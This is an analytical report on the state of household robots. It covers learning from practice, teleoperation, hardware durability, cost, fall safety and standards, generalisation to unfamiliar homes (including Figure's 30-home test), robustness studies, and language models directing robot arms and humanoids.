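The method's effect is clearer in a narrower experiment. The earlier policy often folded an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded it properly 97% of the time. Each attempt lasted at most 200 seconds, so the practice took no more than about 67 hours of robot time. That is a short time, but the practice fixed only one mistake, with one shirt, from one starting position. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

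If every round of practice halved the failure rate, a robot would need six rounds to cut it from 44% to below 1%. Progress may be less regular. In the box task, the number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second.

Robots have also used π0.6, the model behind π∗0.6, to do paid work. Weave Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, uses it to fold customers' clothes in a laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes the figure in its title to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, so it is not a success rate. A robot that took two minutes to fold each shirt and needed help for ten seconds of that time would score 92%, even though it needed help with every shirt.

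At 92% autonomy, a robot needs about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift. Adding Weave's recordings to the pretraining data halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. A second company, Ultra, ran a full shift of packing online orders at 96.4% autonomy. These are good results on real customers' goods, and they suggest that reliability improves when robots work and send back data. But each robot does only one job, and both companies keep people ready to step in.

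### What a person can do with the same body

Teleoperation can show whether a robot's policy or its body needs improvement, as it did with NEO's chores. But if a skilled operator also fails, the cause may be poor controls or camera views rather than the body.

*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) describes an unusually thorough version of this test. People did ten everyday tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, 40 times each. They first used their own hands, then controlled a pair of robot arms in several ways.

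| Method | Sum of average times for the ten tasks | Successful trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 137 seconds | 397 of 400 |
| Moving a model arm that the robot copies | 1,090 seconds | 328 of 400 |
| The same idea, with force feedback | 990 seconds | 360 of 400 |
| Virtual-reality controls | 1,465 seconds | 309 of 400 |
| Model arm with learned assistance | 844 seconds | 394 of 400 |

People took eight times as long with the plain model arm as they did by hand. Folding the towel took 179 seconds instead of 22, and picking up a spoon took 231 seconds instead of 19. They also failed in 18% of trials, which might suggest that the robot's body wasn't good enough.

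The last row of the table counts against that explanation. The researchers trained a network on 500 earlier recordings to estimate when a movement was heading for failure, and it made the model arm harder to push in that direction. With the same robot arms, people then succeeded almost as often as by hand, so most of the failures came from how the arms were controlled, not from the arms themselves. People were still six times slower than by hand, and this test can't establish whether slow arms or awkward controls were the cause.

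The slowdown varies a lot between systems. In *TeleDex* (2026), seven first-time users steered a robot hand with a phone after two minutes of practice. They completed every task, taking about three times as long as a person deliberately moving at a pace suitable for teaching a robot. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) also found a threefold slowdown, on an eye-surgery task. The operators moved the instrument along a shorter path but made 3.5 times as many separate movements, and they were still getting faster with practice. Better displays also help. In *PUPPET* (2026), the average time fell from 95 seconds with a flat screen to 69 seconds with a virtual-reality headset.

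A policy can be faster than the people who demonstrated the task. RECAP more than doubled the hourly output of π∗0.6 on espresso and varied laundry without changing the robot's arms. Some of the slowness of household robots therefore comes from the demonstrations, and better training can remove it.

NEO completed its chores under remote control, but slowly. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water, two minutes to fold a sweater and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, according to DroneXL (2025). When fetching the bottle, it struggled mainly with the refrigerator door, according to Notebookcheck. The robot also nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher, according to Joanna Stern, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). The near-fall was probably due to a fault in the body or its balance control, which a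 better policy for handling dishes wouldn't fix.

### Hands, motors, batteries and price

Brooks thinks hands are the weakest part of a robot's body. Engineers have built human-like hands for decades, but he says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial work. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s.

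Simple grippers are more useful than many roboticists expected. Benjie Holson, who designed the Robot Olympics, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Sometimes, though, the grippers are too big for a task. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, a problem that more training could not have solved.

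Wear may be a bigger problem than strength. iFixit lists NEO's specifications as 2,000,000 load cycles under normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. A part that went through ten cycles a minute for six hours a day would reach 2,000,000 in about 18 months. At the higher load it would last 28 days, although few household movements are that demanding. 1X promises to replace worn parts within a day, which suggests that the company expects replacements to be routine.

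A robot's monthly cost depends as much on how long it lasts as on its price. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs $333 a month. If it lasts only 18 months, it costs $1,111 a month, which is more than the roughly $758 a month for a professional cleaner who charges $175 for a weekly visit. Repairs could extend the robot's life, but they would add to the cost.

Limited battery life is inconvenient, but it probably doesn't explain why household robots have advanced slowly. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours and wheeled robots for 10 to 20 hours. The household robot NEO runs for four hours, which is enough for most chores if it recharges between them. Noise also looks manageable, since NEO's specifications list 22 decibels, which is quieter than a whisper.

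Trade restrictions could make robots more expensive. Their electric motors need permanent magnets, and China has about 90% of the world's capacity to make them, according to a McKinsey estimate in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). China also makes the cheapest humanoids. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises wireless devices in the United States, put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of security risks. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) explains that new models on the list can't get the approval they generally need for sale. American households may therefore be unable to buy the next cheap humanoid from China.

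### Falling robots

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Today's humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to push against the ground. If one stumbles and its feet leave the ground, he argues, the motors' energy goes into the legs, which can swing into anything nearby.

The danger from a humanoid robot grows quickly with its size, though small ones seem safe. If a robot is enlarged by a factor of s in every direction, its mass grows by a factor of s³. Brooks concludes that a robot twice as tall has to put in eight times as much energy. The energy of a fall grows even faster, because a taller robot also falls further. That energy is mgh, where m is the mass, g the strength of gravity and h the height of the centre of mass, so it grows by a factor of s⁴, or 16 times for a robot twice as tall.

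NEO weighs 30 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 85 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases about 250 joules, roughly the energy of a 7-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 3.6 metres. A humanoid of the same height and twice the weight would release 500 joules. A person in the way would absorb only part of the energy, and NEO's soft body would spread the impact. The low weight helps, but a fall onto a toddler could still cause serious injury.

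Emergency stops are another problem. Cutting the power makes most industrial machines safe, but a walking robot collapses when it loses power. Novanta, a supplier helping to write a safety standard for such robots, calls this kind of instability a new challenge for designers.

Factories can put a barrier around the robot. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, pointed out that this is already accepted practice and expected a robot that could safely leave its enclosure within about 24 months. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell, was sceptical. A household robot has to work within reach of people, for example to hand them a glass of water, so it must meet the harder requirement of being safe without a barrier from the start.

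### Rules for household robots

The main international standard for walking robots won't cover homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is likely around mid-2028.

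For household robots, the draft refers manufacturers to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. A new edition was in the final stage of approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique, but ISO had not yet published it. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The rules depend on what a robot does and where, so the same humanoid may have to meet different standards in a factory and in a kitchen. Companies can sell a robot before the relevant standard is published, but it is then harder to prove that the robot complies with the rules.

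China is writing its own rules for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports on a draft plan to produce the standards by 2028, covering testing and safety as well as technical matters. Stan's *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (2026) describes a separate ethics draft that would require tamper-proof identity codes. The codes might help investigators trace a robot after an accident but wouldn't prevent the accident.

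Standards lag behind the technology, as *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concluded from a review of 121 studies. But there is little sign that missing standards have kept useful robots out of homes so far. 1X took orders for NEO without waiting for a standard for walking robots. Regulation could become a much bigger obstacle after the first serious injury, especially if the manufacturer can't show that it followed an accepted test.

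### Slow robots, wheels and remote help

Weave already sells a home robot that avoids many of these problems. Isaac 0 costs about $8,000 and folds laundry in 30 to 90 minutes, with remote specialists correcting its mistakes (Jungco, *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, 2026). It stands in one place and plugs into the wall (Electronics360, *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription*, 2026), so it has no battery to run down and can't fall over while walking. It is good evidence that companies can sell a household robot before solving reliability or walking. But it does only one chore, and somebody still has to bring it the laundry and put the clothes away.

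Slowness matters less in a home than in a factory. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. Slow movement is also safer, because halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. But at that speed, two hours of daily chores would take ten hours. NEO would need at least two recharges, and its parts would spend more time under load.

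Wheels solve most of the falling problem, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have them. Weave's next robot, Isaac 1, has a wheeled base and an eight-hour battery, according to Noqta. A wheeled robot can stop safely when it loses power, but it generally can't climb stairs, so a family in a two-storey house would need a second robot or have to carry the first. A wheeled robot can still trap a finger or drop a hot pan.

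Remote helpers can cover many failures, but they cost money. If robots need help 8% of the time, one person could in theory look after 12 of them, but if the calls for help came at random, two or more robots would need help at once about a quarter of the time. With five robots per person, this falls to about 5%. At a wage of $20 an hour, each robot would then cost $4 an hour in human help. A robot working four hours a day would cost $480 a month, about as much as 1X charges to rent the robot.

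The owner also gives up some privacy, because the remote helper has to see inside the home. Isaac 1's owners can physically disable its cameras when they aren't using the robot, but a helper can't assist it remotely while the cameras are off.

Remote help also comes too late for some mistakes. A specialist can untangle a sleeve ten minutes after the robot gets stuck, but can stop a pan from tipping only if they are already watching. A company that relied on remote specialists to prevent cooking accidents would therefore need one person for every robot at a stove.

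## Do learned skills carry over to unfamiliar homes?

A company can remotely help a robot that gets stuck, but it can't afford to collect training data in every customer's home before the robot starts work. A household robot's skills therefore have to carry over to homes it has never entered. Physical Intelligence considers this a bigger challenge than dexterity. Whether skills carry over is also the main test of the view that robots only lack data. If that view is right, robots trained on more varied data should do better in unfamiliar homes, and should eventually manage chores that nobody trained them to do. There is now good evidence for the first prediction but little for the second.

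### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

In the largest test so far, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The company published the results on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder, called the ability to generalise "the holy grail for robotics" and posted four hours of video from the homes.

The robots ran Helix 2.5, which Figure had pretrained on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour. Engineers then fine-tuned the model on each chore separately, producing three policies. Index follows Figure's Project Go-Big, for which the company partnered with Brookfield, owner of more than 100,000 homes. By September, according to 华尔街见闻, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of human experience every second.

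Figure calls its results in 30 unfamiliar homes zero-shot. The term fits the homes and the objects, but not the chores, which the policies were fine-tuned to do. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, explains that Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the chore data. An AI model checked for overlaps, and a person reviewed its findings. Figure did not change any policy between homes.

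A robot got no credit for finishing only part of a chore, and if a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Before each trial, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the beds. Figure ran 140 trials of each chore, or four to five per home, then repeated the test with policies that had the same design and were trained on the same chore data, but were not pretrained on Index.

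| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without Index | With Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, with the duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
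| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports 9% for the policies without Index, although its counts come to 8.3%. The difference between 8% and 56% is far too large to be due to chance. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), which should mean the judges didn't know which policy they were watching.

Scores for whole chores understate how reliably the robot handles each object. If its success with each toy is independent of the others, a robot that clears all 14 toys 40% of the time puts away each toy about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel. Without Index, the rates would be about 81% per toy and 54% per towel. Pretraining on human behaviour therefore seems to have removed about two thirds of the errors with toys and three quarters of those with towels. That is a large improvement, though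 smaller than the rise from 8% to 56% suggests.

The policies without Index were also a weak baseline. They started from random numbers, as Helix 2.5 did before its pretraining, whereas most robot companies start from a model that has already learned from images and text. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, is a more informative comparison because it started from such a model. Figure had trained Helix 02 on the same chores with data from the one site where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much chore data. If that comparison is fair, most of Helix 2.5's failures would have happened in a familiar home too.

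The videos show some useful behaviour. In one run, described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot missed its grasp on the last toy and tried again from a different angle. It finished the room in about a minute and a half, though a person had handed it the basket. In other runs, the robot stepped back to get a better stance or walked round to the far side of the bed. Folding four towels took more than five minutes.

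The homes may have been easier than most. Figure chose them and supplied the toys, towels and bedding, although the robot had to use the sofas, beds and tables already there. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) describes them as still looking like 30 well-lit show homes. A family's living room can also have cables, half-finished jigsaw puzzles and other things that don't belong in the toy basket, and a toddler may take the toys out after the robot puts them away.

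### What the scaling law measures

Figure also reported a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids. Its engineers trained four models on portions of Index, each twice as large as the one before, so that the largest had eight times as much data as the smallest. They kept the size of the model and the later training on chores the same. They then plotted two quantities:

- Horizontal axis: the amount of Index data used in pretraining.
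- Vertical axis: the model's error in predicting a robot's next action after fine-tuning.

The error fell smoothly with each doubling. Before training the fourth model, Figure predicted its error from the first three. The prediction was off by only 0.54% of the total change in error across the eightfold range.

That is impressively accurate, but three doublings don't show what would happen with 100 times as much data. Figure is betting heavily on the trend and has committed to spend $3.5 billion on computing power. Like Generalist's scaling law, Figure's covers only prediction error, so it can't be used to predict how many more beds the robot would make. Figure reported success rates only for policies with no Index data and policies with the full pretraining, so it's unclear whether the last doubling added two percentage points to the success rate or 20.

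*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) measured both prediction error and success, with much less data. The researchers selected about 1,850 hours of video from 18,000 hours recorded by cameras worn by people. They trained models on between 1% and 100% of this selection and kept the amount of robot data constant. As the human video grew a hundredfold, the error in predicting wrist movement on a real robot fell by about 20%, but success in simulated kitchens rose only from 38.3% to 43.8%.

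The 5.5-point gain is probably real, but it is small for 100 times as much data. With 240 trials per model, it amounts to about 13 extra successes, which could easily be luck on its own. But a second type of model, which also learns to predict what the camera will record next, improved by almost the same amount, from 39.6% to 45.4%.

These results don't refute Figure's. Yuan and colleagues started from models that had already learned from images or video, so human recordings had less to add, and their whole collection was smaller than what Index receives in an hour. Their more worrying finding is that more video improved predictions of where the wrist should go but didn't consistently improve predictions of finger movements or wrist rotation. They suspect this is because human hands differ too much from robot hands and software doesn't track fingers accurately enough. If the same is true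 of Index, more video would help a robot reach the right place on a jar but wouldn't reliably help it unscrew the lid.

The variety of the training video mattered far more than the amount. When the researchers trained on video from one source instead of a similar amount from several, the prediction error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high, although the robot data may also have differed between the two cases.

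### Whether 56% counts as generalisation

Two rival roboticists quickly criticised Helix 2.5, 极客公园 reports. Tony Zhao, co-founder of Sunday, pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time, and said that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems at a new company, praised Figure for publishing its numbers but called them proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise. In his view, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

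Zhao is right that few people would want a robot this unreliable. Sunday's own ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments without help, or 99.1%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because each of Figure's trials required four towels in a row. But even counting towels individually, Helix 2.5 makes an error on about 11 in 100, while ACT-2 failed on about one garment in 100. That gap is big, but it would mean less if Sunday's robot was working in a place it had trained in, which would make its task easier. Zhao also has an interest in the comparison, because Sunday is developing a home robot too.

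Ensslen's definition combines how well a robot does a chore with how well that skill carries over to unfamiliar homes, and a robot company needs to distinguish the two. A person who burns half the dinners they cook, whether at home or at a friend's house, is a bad cook, but their skill carries over to the other kitchen. Measuring transfer requires comparing the same robot's success in familiar and unfamiliar homes. A robot that fails equally often in both needs to get better at the chore, while one that fails much more often in unfamiliar homes needs data from more homes.

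By this measure, Helix 2.5 seems to generalise quite well to new homes. Ensslen would have a stronger case if he had focused on the chores, because Figure had to prepare a separate policy for each of the three. A robot that needs a separate policy for each chore isn't general-purpose, even if it can work in many homes.

### How many homes a robot has to learn from

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence had already compared how its π0.5 model performed in familiar and unfamiliar homes. It trained versions of the model on data that mobile robots had collected in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version learned from the same number of examples, so the versions differed in the variety of places. The company then tested them in mock homes that were not in the data. The four test chores were moving dishes to the sink, filling a drawer, putting clothes in a laundry basket and making a bed.

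The average score generally rose with the number of training locations, and the version trained in 104 locations roughly matched one trained in the test homes. At least for these simple chores, training in about a hundred homes removed most of the disadvantage of being somewhere new. This is encouraging for the data view, because the mobile robots had supplied only about 400 hours of recordings.

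The 400 hours weren't enough by themselves, though. Physical Intelligence also pretrained π0.5 on data from other robots, images from the web and written subtasks. Without this extra data, the score fell sharply. Even a version trained in the test homes did much worse than the full version, which had not trained there.

The robots had more trouble with new objects than with new homes. In a separate test, they had to pick up whichever item a person named and put it in a drawer or sink. As the number of training locations grew, they improved faster with new objects of familiar kinds than with kinds of object missing from the training data.

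Unlike Figure's results, these scores include partial credit for unfinished chores. Most trials also took place in mock homes that Physical Intelligence had built. In three real homes, the company tested three chores ten times each and got similar scores. So π0.5 shows that a robot can do nearly as well in unfamiliar homes as in familiar ones, but not that it can finish the chores reliably in either.

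### From people to robots, and from one robot to another

Taking robots into even a hundred homes is expensive, so companies would much rather train them on recordings of people. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), Physical Intelligence researchers fine-tuned models on robot and human data together, then tested them in four situations that appeared only in the human data. The human data helped little when the models' robot pretraining had little variety, but it nearly doubled performance when the pretraining included enough different scenes, tasks and robots.

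The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on varied data represents a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways, so it can learn from a person putting away a plate much as it would from a robot doing the same. A model trained on only one or two robots lacks the variety of data it needs to connect human and robot actions.

Figure's result is hard to reconcile with this. Helix 2.5 had no robot data in its pretraining, yet Index raised its success rate enormously. Perhaps a very large collection of human behaviour makes varied robot data unnecessary, or perhaps the data for each chore were enough for the model to learn how human hand movements correspond to the robot's. Figure's humanoid also has hands with fingers, which makes that correspondence easier to learn than it would be for a gripper. Whether varied robot data is needed matters a great deal for costs, because human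 video is much cheaper than robot data.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, is meant to combine skills in new ways and work on new robot bodies. Besides naming a task, its prompts can include detailed instructions and generated images of what the scene should look like at the next stage. This helps the model combine skills that it learned separately, for instance to use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. It also allowed a robot to fold laundry when the training data had examples of other robots doing so but none of that robot. *RDT2* describes a model with a similar aim, trained on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld device.

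Transferring skills from one arm design to another would save robot makers a lot of money, since they could redesign an arm without collecting all their data again. It is less useful to an owner who wants their current robot to do something new.

### What small changes do to a policy

If robots transfer so well to new homes, small changes in a familiar setting should hardly affect them. Several 2026 tests found the opposite.

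In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 model in simulated kitchens. They ran each trial twice from the same starting scene, changing one thing the second time, such as the angle of a camera. Without any change, the model succeeded 73.8% of the time on four tasks: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce.

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 policies on simulated tasks that changed partway through. As the gripper approached the object, the researchers moved the object, shifted the camera or altered something else. They compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change, for 8,000 pairs per policy. Every policy did worse with the changes, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points overall. π0.5's score fell from 79.7% to 65.7%.

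| Change | Test | Drop in success, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera images blurred slightly, moderately or heavily | Wang and colleagues | 18.8, 51.3 and 73.8 |
| Camera turned by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees | Wang and colleagues | 0, 18.8 and 13.8 |
| Robot starts about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres out of place, and slightly turned | Wang and colleagues | 7.5, 15.0 and 26.3 |
| Lights dimmed to 80%, 60% or 40% | Wang and colleagues | 1.2, a gain of 2.5, and 2.5 |
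| Object or its destination moved during the task | Zhang and colleagues | 21.2 to 52.4, depending on the policy |
| Camera moved or its images became noisy during the task | Zhang and colleagues | 13.3 to 49.7 |
| Lighting, colours or clutter changed during the task | Zhang and colleagues | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| Obstacle appeared during the task | Zhang and colleagues | 1.8 to 8.3 |

Heavy blur reduced success to zero, which is a concern because steam and greasy fingers can blur a household robot's camera. A mobile robot will also often stop 10 centimetres from the ideal spot, and this alone reduced GR00T N1.5's successes by about a third. Lighting hardly mattered, so the tidiness of Figure's rented homes was probably a bigger advantage than their good light.

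In most cases, moving the object hurt performance the most. One reason is that a robot partway through a chunk of planned movements keeps reaching for where the object was. This can't be the whole explanation, because the drop persisted at every setting when Zhang and colleagues varied how often some policies took in new images. This is a problem in homes with children or pets, where objects move while the robot is reaching for them.

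Both tests used simulations and policies trained on narrower data than Helix 2.5 was. A humanoid's camera moves whenever it walks, so its policy must handle many angles, while a policy that has always received images from nearly the same position may depend on that position. The results therefore probably overstate how fragile the best household robots are. Wang and colleagues could also use only one model, because two others they tried succeeded in one and two of 40 trials, respectively, before anything changed.

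The researchers started with 16 kitchen tasks that GR00T N1.5 had trained on and kept only the four with a success rate of at least 60%. Among the other 12, the model loaded a dishwasher in 9 of 20 trials, seared meat in 7 of 20 and failed all ten attempts to get the toast. For most of the 16 tasks, the model's main problem was the chore itself, which it couldn't do reliably even before the kitchen changed.

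The best evidence from real robots comes from a much simpler setting. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0 to pick up a block, stand a cup upright and put a block in a pot. They then ran 2,331 trials across up to 121 object positions, three camera views and three table heights, only some of which had appeared in the demonstrations.

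The object's position mattered most, followed by the camera's view and then the height of the table. The unfamiliar positions were only about 15 centimetres from familiar ones. The table moved by 2.5 centimetres and the camera by about 75, so the ranking might be different in another test.

More important for homes, when two things changed at once, performance fell by roughly the sum of the drops that each change caused alone. A new kitchen changes the counter height, the view and the position of every object together, so several small losses could add up to a large one. Liao and colleagues also found that more demonstrations didn't reliably help. Some positions stayed difficult, and in a few cases the robot got worse.

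These results and Figure's can both be right. Policies seem to handle the kinds of variation found in their training data but to do badly with other kinds, even ones a person would barely notice. Data from a hundred homes include many counter heights and camera angles, so another home adds little that is new. This supports the data view, at least for homes. But a robot that works in 30 tidy homes could still fail in one where a pet moves things around, if its training data included nothing similar.

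### Chores that nobody trained

Unfamiliar chores are a much harder test, because even varied training in folding towels doesn't show a robot how to descale a kettle. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* that pretrained policies fail at many new tasks without training on them. The policies may fail to follow the instruction, or never get close enough to success to learn from their own attempts.

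After training on a single demonstration, the robot usually attempted roughly the right thing, though in some cases it succeeded less than 5% of the time. The researchers then let it practise. They kept the large model fixed and trained a small network to correct the robot's movements, using only whether each attempt had succeeded. In simulation, some policies that had almost always failed became fairly successful. A real two-armed robot also improved substantially after about six hours of practice.

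This approach could make new chores much easier to teach, because a demonstration takes a minute or two and the robot can do most of the remaining work. But the robot still has to practice each new chore, which would be awkward in a home. At six hours each, 20 new chores would need 120 hours of practice, and somebody would have to put everything back after each attempt. Practice made a robot more reliable when objects were in slightly different places, but the robot still struggled if the new arrangement required a different way of handling them.

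Generalist's GEN-1.5 needs one short demonstration and no practice, which may be closer to what a household wants, but it isn't clear how well it handles chores that are really new.

It is difficult to be sure that a chore is new to a model. 华尔街见闻 reports that none of Figure's three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, but Index was receiving about 50,000 hours of recordings a day, and 1.9% of that is about 950 hours. A model could therefore have had thousands of hours of bed-making recordings before Figure began to train it on that chore. This matters a lot to anyone trying to find out whether the model can work out a chore for itself or has to see it done first, though a robot that learned to make beds from other people's videos is just as useful to a buyer.

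An outside test could answer both questions. An independent group would test a robot whose policy the company could no longer change, in lived-in homes that the company had never visited. The group would draw chores at random from a long list and sort them by whether the training data showed robots doing them, only people doing them, or neither. As in Figure's test, the robot would have to finish the whole chore, and any human help would count as a failure. Ten chores in each of 30 homes would give 300 trials, enough to measure the overall success rate to within about six percentage points. A human operator would also try the same chores by controlling the same robot remotely, to rule out those that its body can't do.

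The group should run the test twice, once with a model trained on all the company's pretraining data and once with a version trained on an eighth of it. If the version trained on more data did clearly better on chores that no robot had demonstrated, that would be the strongest support yet for the data view. If both versions succeeded in new homes only on chores they had trained for, each additional chore would need its own data, and putting towel-folding robots in a million homes would bring a company little closer to a robot that can cook dinner.

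## Does ability in language and reasoning carry over to physical control?

If physical skill rests on different principles from language and reasoning, better language models should do little for robots. Brooks has made this prediction, and the forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him from an article by Samuel Greengard: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." Since September 2026, however, general-purpose AI models have beaten specialised robot policies on several tests.

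Household work involves both deciding what to do and doing it. A robot has to work out that a greasy pan needs soaking and lift the pan without spilling anything. These results are easy to misread because, in many tests, a language model makes the decisions while other software produces much of the movement.

### A language model in charge of a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from November in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked as a coding agent, controlling the robot by writing and running programs.

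For each of ten tasks, the model first had five practice episodes. It could keep only the notes and code it had written, so anything it learned had to be in those files. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The tasks were to:

- play a melody on a toy piano
- make a checkmating move on a chessboard
- add a number on an abacus
- carry a box to a shelf
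- put a dish in a dishwasher
- load laundry into a washing machine
- fit a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor
- pour water through a coffee dripper
- water potted plants
- walk to a goal

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model reached the walking goal every time. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, so Astra's other 21 successes must have come from the 50 episodes of the remaining five tasks. All the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.

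The perfect walking scores probably reflect a ready-made walking controller, because language models have done very badly at balancing this robot themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported that no model tested ever got a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor. The humanoid test is therefore good evidence that a language model can find objects and direct a robot's hands, but not that it can keep a humanoid upright.

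The failures are hard to attribute to poor reasoning or lack of practice, since putting one dish in a rack takes hardly any reasoning and the models had practised it. A dish can slip and clothes change shape when touched, whereas a piano key stays in place and needs only a push.

### What earlier models got wrong

Language models used to struggle with robot tasks even when they only had to make the decisions. In Butter-Bench, a test published by the company Andon Labs in October 2025, models used ready-made commands to direct a robot vacuum with no arm on errands related to delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

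In tests at Anthropic, Berman and colleagues found similar problems with a real robot dog. The dog had a trained walking policy, so the models only had to steer it. None of them completed a lap of the office corridors, usually because they lost track of the dog's location. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the dog towards a glass door because it mistook the target's reflection for the target.

Newer models navigate much better, at least in simulation. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached the goal in 92% of trials when following directions and found the right object in 82% of searches, though often after long detours.

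Controlling an arm was harder than navigating. In the July tests, models that gave movement commands to a simulated arm completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Giving them more time to reason made little difference. A simple measuring aid helped far more by letting the model move a marker over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. With this aid, the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model, rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks.

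The model already had the right destination for the plate, the stove, but it lacked an accurate estimate of the plate's position. This is some of the best evidence that stronger reasoning doesn't by itself produce physical skill.

### The jump in September 2026

GPT-6 Astra did much better at moving robot arms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Astra chose where each gripper should go, how to turn it and when to close it. Conventional software then calculated the joint angles and planned the path. The researchers used no trained robot policy and did not fine-tune Astra for the tasks.

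Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. Astra had a slight advantage because it was given a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the other policies didn't have. But GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was given the same descriptions and succeeded in only 0.9% of trials.

The average hides an enormous difference between tasks:

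| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 60% | 0.7% |
| Solve an equation with objects | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects by a verbal description | 30% | 0.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Complete a set of four tiles in mahjong | 0% | 90% |

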